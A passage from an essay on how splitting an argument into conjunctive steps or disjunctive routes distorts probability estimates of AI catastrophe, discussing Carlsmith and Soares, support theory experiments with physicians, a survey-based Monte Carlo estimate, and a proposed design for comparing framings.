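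Carlsmith's numbers don't fit the simplest version of this charge. His six credences have the same product as six credences of 0.61. If he tended to give about 0.61 to any step, his three-premise version of the argument would have given a risk of 23%. It gave 4.6%, because he assigned much lower credences to its longer steps. But he was trying to make the two versions agree, so we can't tell what estimate he would have given if he had started with three premises.

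Soares also tested himself, giving the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He correctly guessed that the longer version would produce a lower number. His credences for its six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. A check on the two results would pass, because the longer version adds requirements and so may be less probable. A check on individual premises would find a small conflict. Soares was certain that there would be strong incentives to build the systems, so assuming those incentives shouldn't have changed his credence that alignment is hard, yet he gave it 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. He was rounding to the nearest 5%, which could just barely explain the difference.

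In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some claims do require many things to happen. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. Anyone judging it should estimate the parts separately. He thinks the skill is in splitting an argument into as many parts as it really has. He considers three close to the minimum for his own argument, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to deal with it.

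Carlsmith has also replied to another critic that leaving a claim whole can hide how many assumptions it rests on. Someone who gives 40% to "AI will have disempowered humanity by 2070" may not have considered that developers would have to build the necessary systems before then. Leaving the claim whole avoids the multiple-stage fallacy but makes such oversights more likely.

Carlsmith concedes part of the criticism, however. He told Soares that he had been thinking about revising his credence in premise 5, the step from a trillion dollars of damage to humanity losing nearly all its power, because the two might occur together more often than he had assumed. He was less worried about routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, and doubted that they made up more than half of the risk.

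### Listing the ways something can happen

Psychologists have studied a distortion in the opposite direction. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula. If exactly one of A and B is true, and s is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for each, then her judged probability of A is

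s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's main assumption is that s usually rises when a description lists the ways an event can happen. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 8, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 2/10, or 20%. If listing pandemics, cyberattacks and other causes raises the support for catastrophe to 3.5, the judged probability rises to 3.5/11.5, or about 30%. The list may remind people of causes they had forgotten, or just draw attention to ones they already knew.

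Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested how splitting a category changes its estimated probability. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford to read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list, which also named appendicitis and two infections. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, but the same diagnoses totalled 69% on the long list. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

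The researchers had told all the doctors that their probabilities should add up to 100%. Each doctor's probabilities could therefore be coherent and still depend heavily on the list, just as the estimate from a chain of steps can depend heavily on the number of steps.

The effect can also produce incoherence when people judge each possibility separately. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians about a heart attack patient, and each judged one of four prognoses that together covered every case. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether the patient would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99%, so an auditor who used only the negation check would have missed the incoherence.

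Evidence that fits every possibility can further inflate the total of separately estimated probabilities. Koehler and colleagues asked people which of four social sciences a student was majoring in, given one course the student had taken. The four probabilities added up to more when the course was typical of social science students in general, although such a course can't make all four majors more likely at once. Similarly, news of rapid AI progress might lead someone to raise her estimate for every route to catastrophe without checking what the estimates add up to.

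Later research found that listing only unlikely examples can lower an estimate, perhaps because they make the whole category seem far-fetched. Language models may also behave differently from people. Li and colleagues found that Jev's separate probabilities for three exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average, as support theory predicts. But neither Jev nor Qwen gave a higher probability to "not X" when the question named the two remaining labels. The prompt had already defined all three labels, so naming them couldn't remind the models of anything they had missed. An open-ended question about catastrophe might produce a different result.

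### Requirements and routes

An author can therefore push an estimate down by listing things that must all happen, or up by listing things that would each be enough. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the second case as the mirror image of the first. The table shows the result of choosing moderate-looking numbers in each format.

| How the argument is split | Credence in each part | Probability of the conclusion |
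|---|---|---|
| Five requirements, each assuming the earlier ones | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Five independent routes, any of which is enough | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Five routes that can't happen together | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Six requirements, each assuming the earlier ones | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Six independent routes, any of which is enough | 0.5 | 0.984 |

The second and third rows use the same credences, so an author who lists routes also has to say how they overlap. If all five routes had the same cause and always happened together, the conclusion's probability would be only 0.2.

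Restating an argument as reasons for the opposite conclusion doesn't necessarily remove the distortion. Carlsmith listed six reasons why there might be no catastrophe, to correct for people's tendency to give any claim a low probability when they want to seem sceptical. But only one of the six has to be true for safety. Soares objects that this repeats the original distortion by pushing a moderately uncertain reader towards a 63 in 64 chance of safety.

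Soares's alternative is to list things that must all go right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously. With chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the probability of survival would be 22.5%. Soares says these aren't his own numbers. Carlsmith found the example useful but replied that its result depends on whether all three things are necessary. People might survive even if AI arrives sooner, or a less competent field might still solve an easy problem.

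### Sampling the premises

So far, each premise has had a single credence. The 2022 essay "Dissolving AI Risk" instead examines what happens when people disagree about every premise. Its author surveyed 42 readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk. Respondents answered six questions, adapted from Carlsmith's argument, about a catastrophe caused by a system out of human control, assuming that someone had built artificial general intelligence.

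The author's program picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another respondent's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six numbers. It did this 5,000 times. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method to study why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulated cases and 50% or more in about 5%. Many results were low because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and the other answers can't raise it.

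The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. The exact calculation converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies all 5,000 odds together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back into a probability. The author's computer couldn't take the 5,000th root, so the essay uses a close approximation. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results is 9.65%. The difference between 1% and 0.01% has little effect on an ordinary mean, although one is a hundred times the other. A geometric mean fully reflects that ratio, which is why some forecasters prefer it for combining different people's opinions. The author only weakly preferred it and considered the spread of results more important than any average.

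A commenter objected that a probability used for betting should be the ordinary mean. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether an event has a 1% or a 49% chance of happening. By the law of total probability, its chance is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. A bet that pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't is worth $5 on average, but someone using the 9% estimate would turn it down.

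The objection is decisive if the simulated results represent worlds we might live in, each equally likely. Anyone who believed that and put the probability of catastrophe at 1.6% would be incoherent, because her own numbers imply 9.65%. If the results are only a way of pooling opinions, 1.6% is easier to defend. But then the survey doesn't show the essay's main claim, that we have a 50% chance of living in a world where the risk is below 3%.

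Mixing different people's answers also changes the result. Suppose one person gives 10% to all six steps and another gives 99% to all six. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a program instead picks each step's answer at random from the two people, the average falls to 2.6%, because most of the combinations contain several answers of 10%. The effect in the survey was smaller but still large.

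| How the survey's answers were multiplied | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's six answers together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random between people | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Another commenter replaced the answers with random numbers between 10% and 90%. The product of six such numbers has an arithmetic mean of about 1.6% and a geometric mean of about 0.7%. A low result from six steps is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone knows the risk is low.

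The author merged some of the steps by multiplying answers people had already given, which left four steps and hardly changed the geometric mean. We can't tell from this whether people would have answered a four-step questionnaire differently, which is what the multiple-stage fallacy is about.

### Comparing several ways of splitting the same claim

Checking for this distortion requires asking for the probability of the same conclusion in more than one way. An experimenter could ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 directly, then through a chain of requirements for catastrophe, and then through a chain of requirements for safety. A language model should answer each version in a new session. With people, the experimenter could randomly assign each person one version, or give the same people all three versions several weeks apart.

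One person could coherently hold both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the 22.5% for survival in Soares's example, though they look like opposite views. Together they cover only 27.5% of the possible futures, and neither chain gives the probability of catastrophe in the rest. Before the chains can be compared, each needs one more question, about what happens if at least one of its requirements fails. The last step of each chain is the outcome itself. The answers below are invented.

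| Version | Chain | If a requirement fails | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | None | Not asked | 0.15 |
| Catastrophe requires powerful AI, misalignment, an attempt to take control, and success | 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.105 | 0.02 chance of catastrophe | 0.12 |
| Safety requires time to prepare, a solution to alignment, and no other disaster | 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.42 | 0.50 chance of catastrophe | 0.29 |

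Each row is coherent, but the three totals can't all be right. The pattern fits the multiple-stage fallacy, since each chain makes its own outcome look less likely than the direct answer does. To test that explanation, the experimenter could give other groups, or new sessions of the model, versions with more or fewer steps. If extra steps lower the estimate of catastrophe in one chain and raise it in the other, the format is probably responsible. She should also repeat each version unchanged to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

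Asking about some of the steps together would also help. In the catastrophe chain, the last two steps imply that misaligned systems would succeed in taking control 25% of the time. If the forecaster says 40% when asked directly, the experimenter knows that the chain and the direct answer disagree about those two steps.

There is a little evidence from similar comparisons. Garfinkel was surprised by how small the product of his own credences was, which fits the multiple-stage fallacy. But in the survey for "Dissolving AI Risk", respondents' overall estimates roughly matched the product of their six answers. That counts somewhat against a large distortion, although respondents answered all the questions in one questionnaire and could have adjusted one estimate to fit the others.

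If one person or model gives different totals for the same conclusion, and the difference is larger than rounding and random variation can explain, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The error may be in the direct estimate rather than the chain. People sometimes judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts (the *conjunction fallacy*), and a direct estimate of a vivid catastrophe may be too high for the same reason. If different groups answer the different versions, a mismatch shows that the format affects answers, but not that any individual is incoherent. The experimenter should calculate each person's total before averaging, since multiplying a group's average credences can create a gap by itself.

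The forecaster could look for the answer that makes the three totals in the table differ. Averaging them would give about 0.19 but wouldn't explain the difference. If she keeps her direct estimate of 0.15 and the 0.42 for the safety chain, the chance of catastrophe when a requirement fails must be 0.15/0.58, or about 26%, instead of the 50% she gave. She can then ask whether humanity would survive three times out of four without enough time to prepare or without a solution to alignment.
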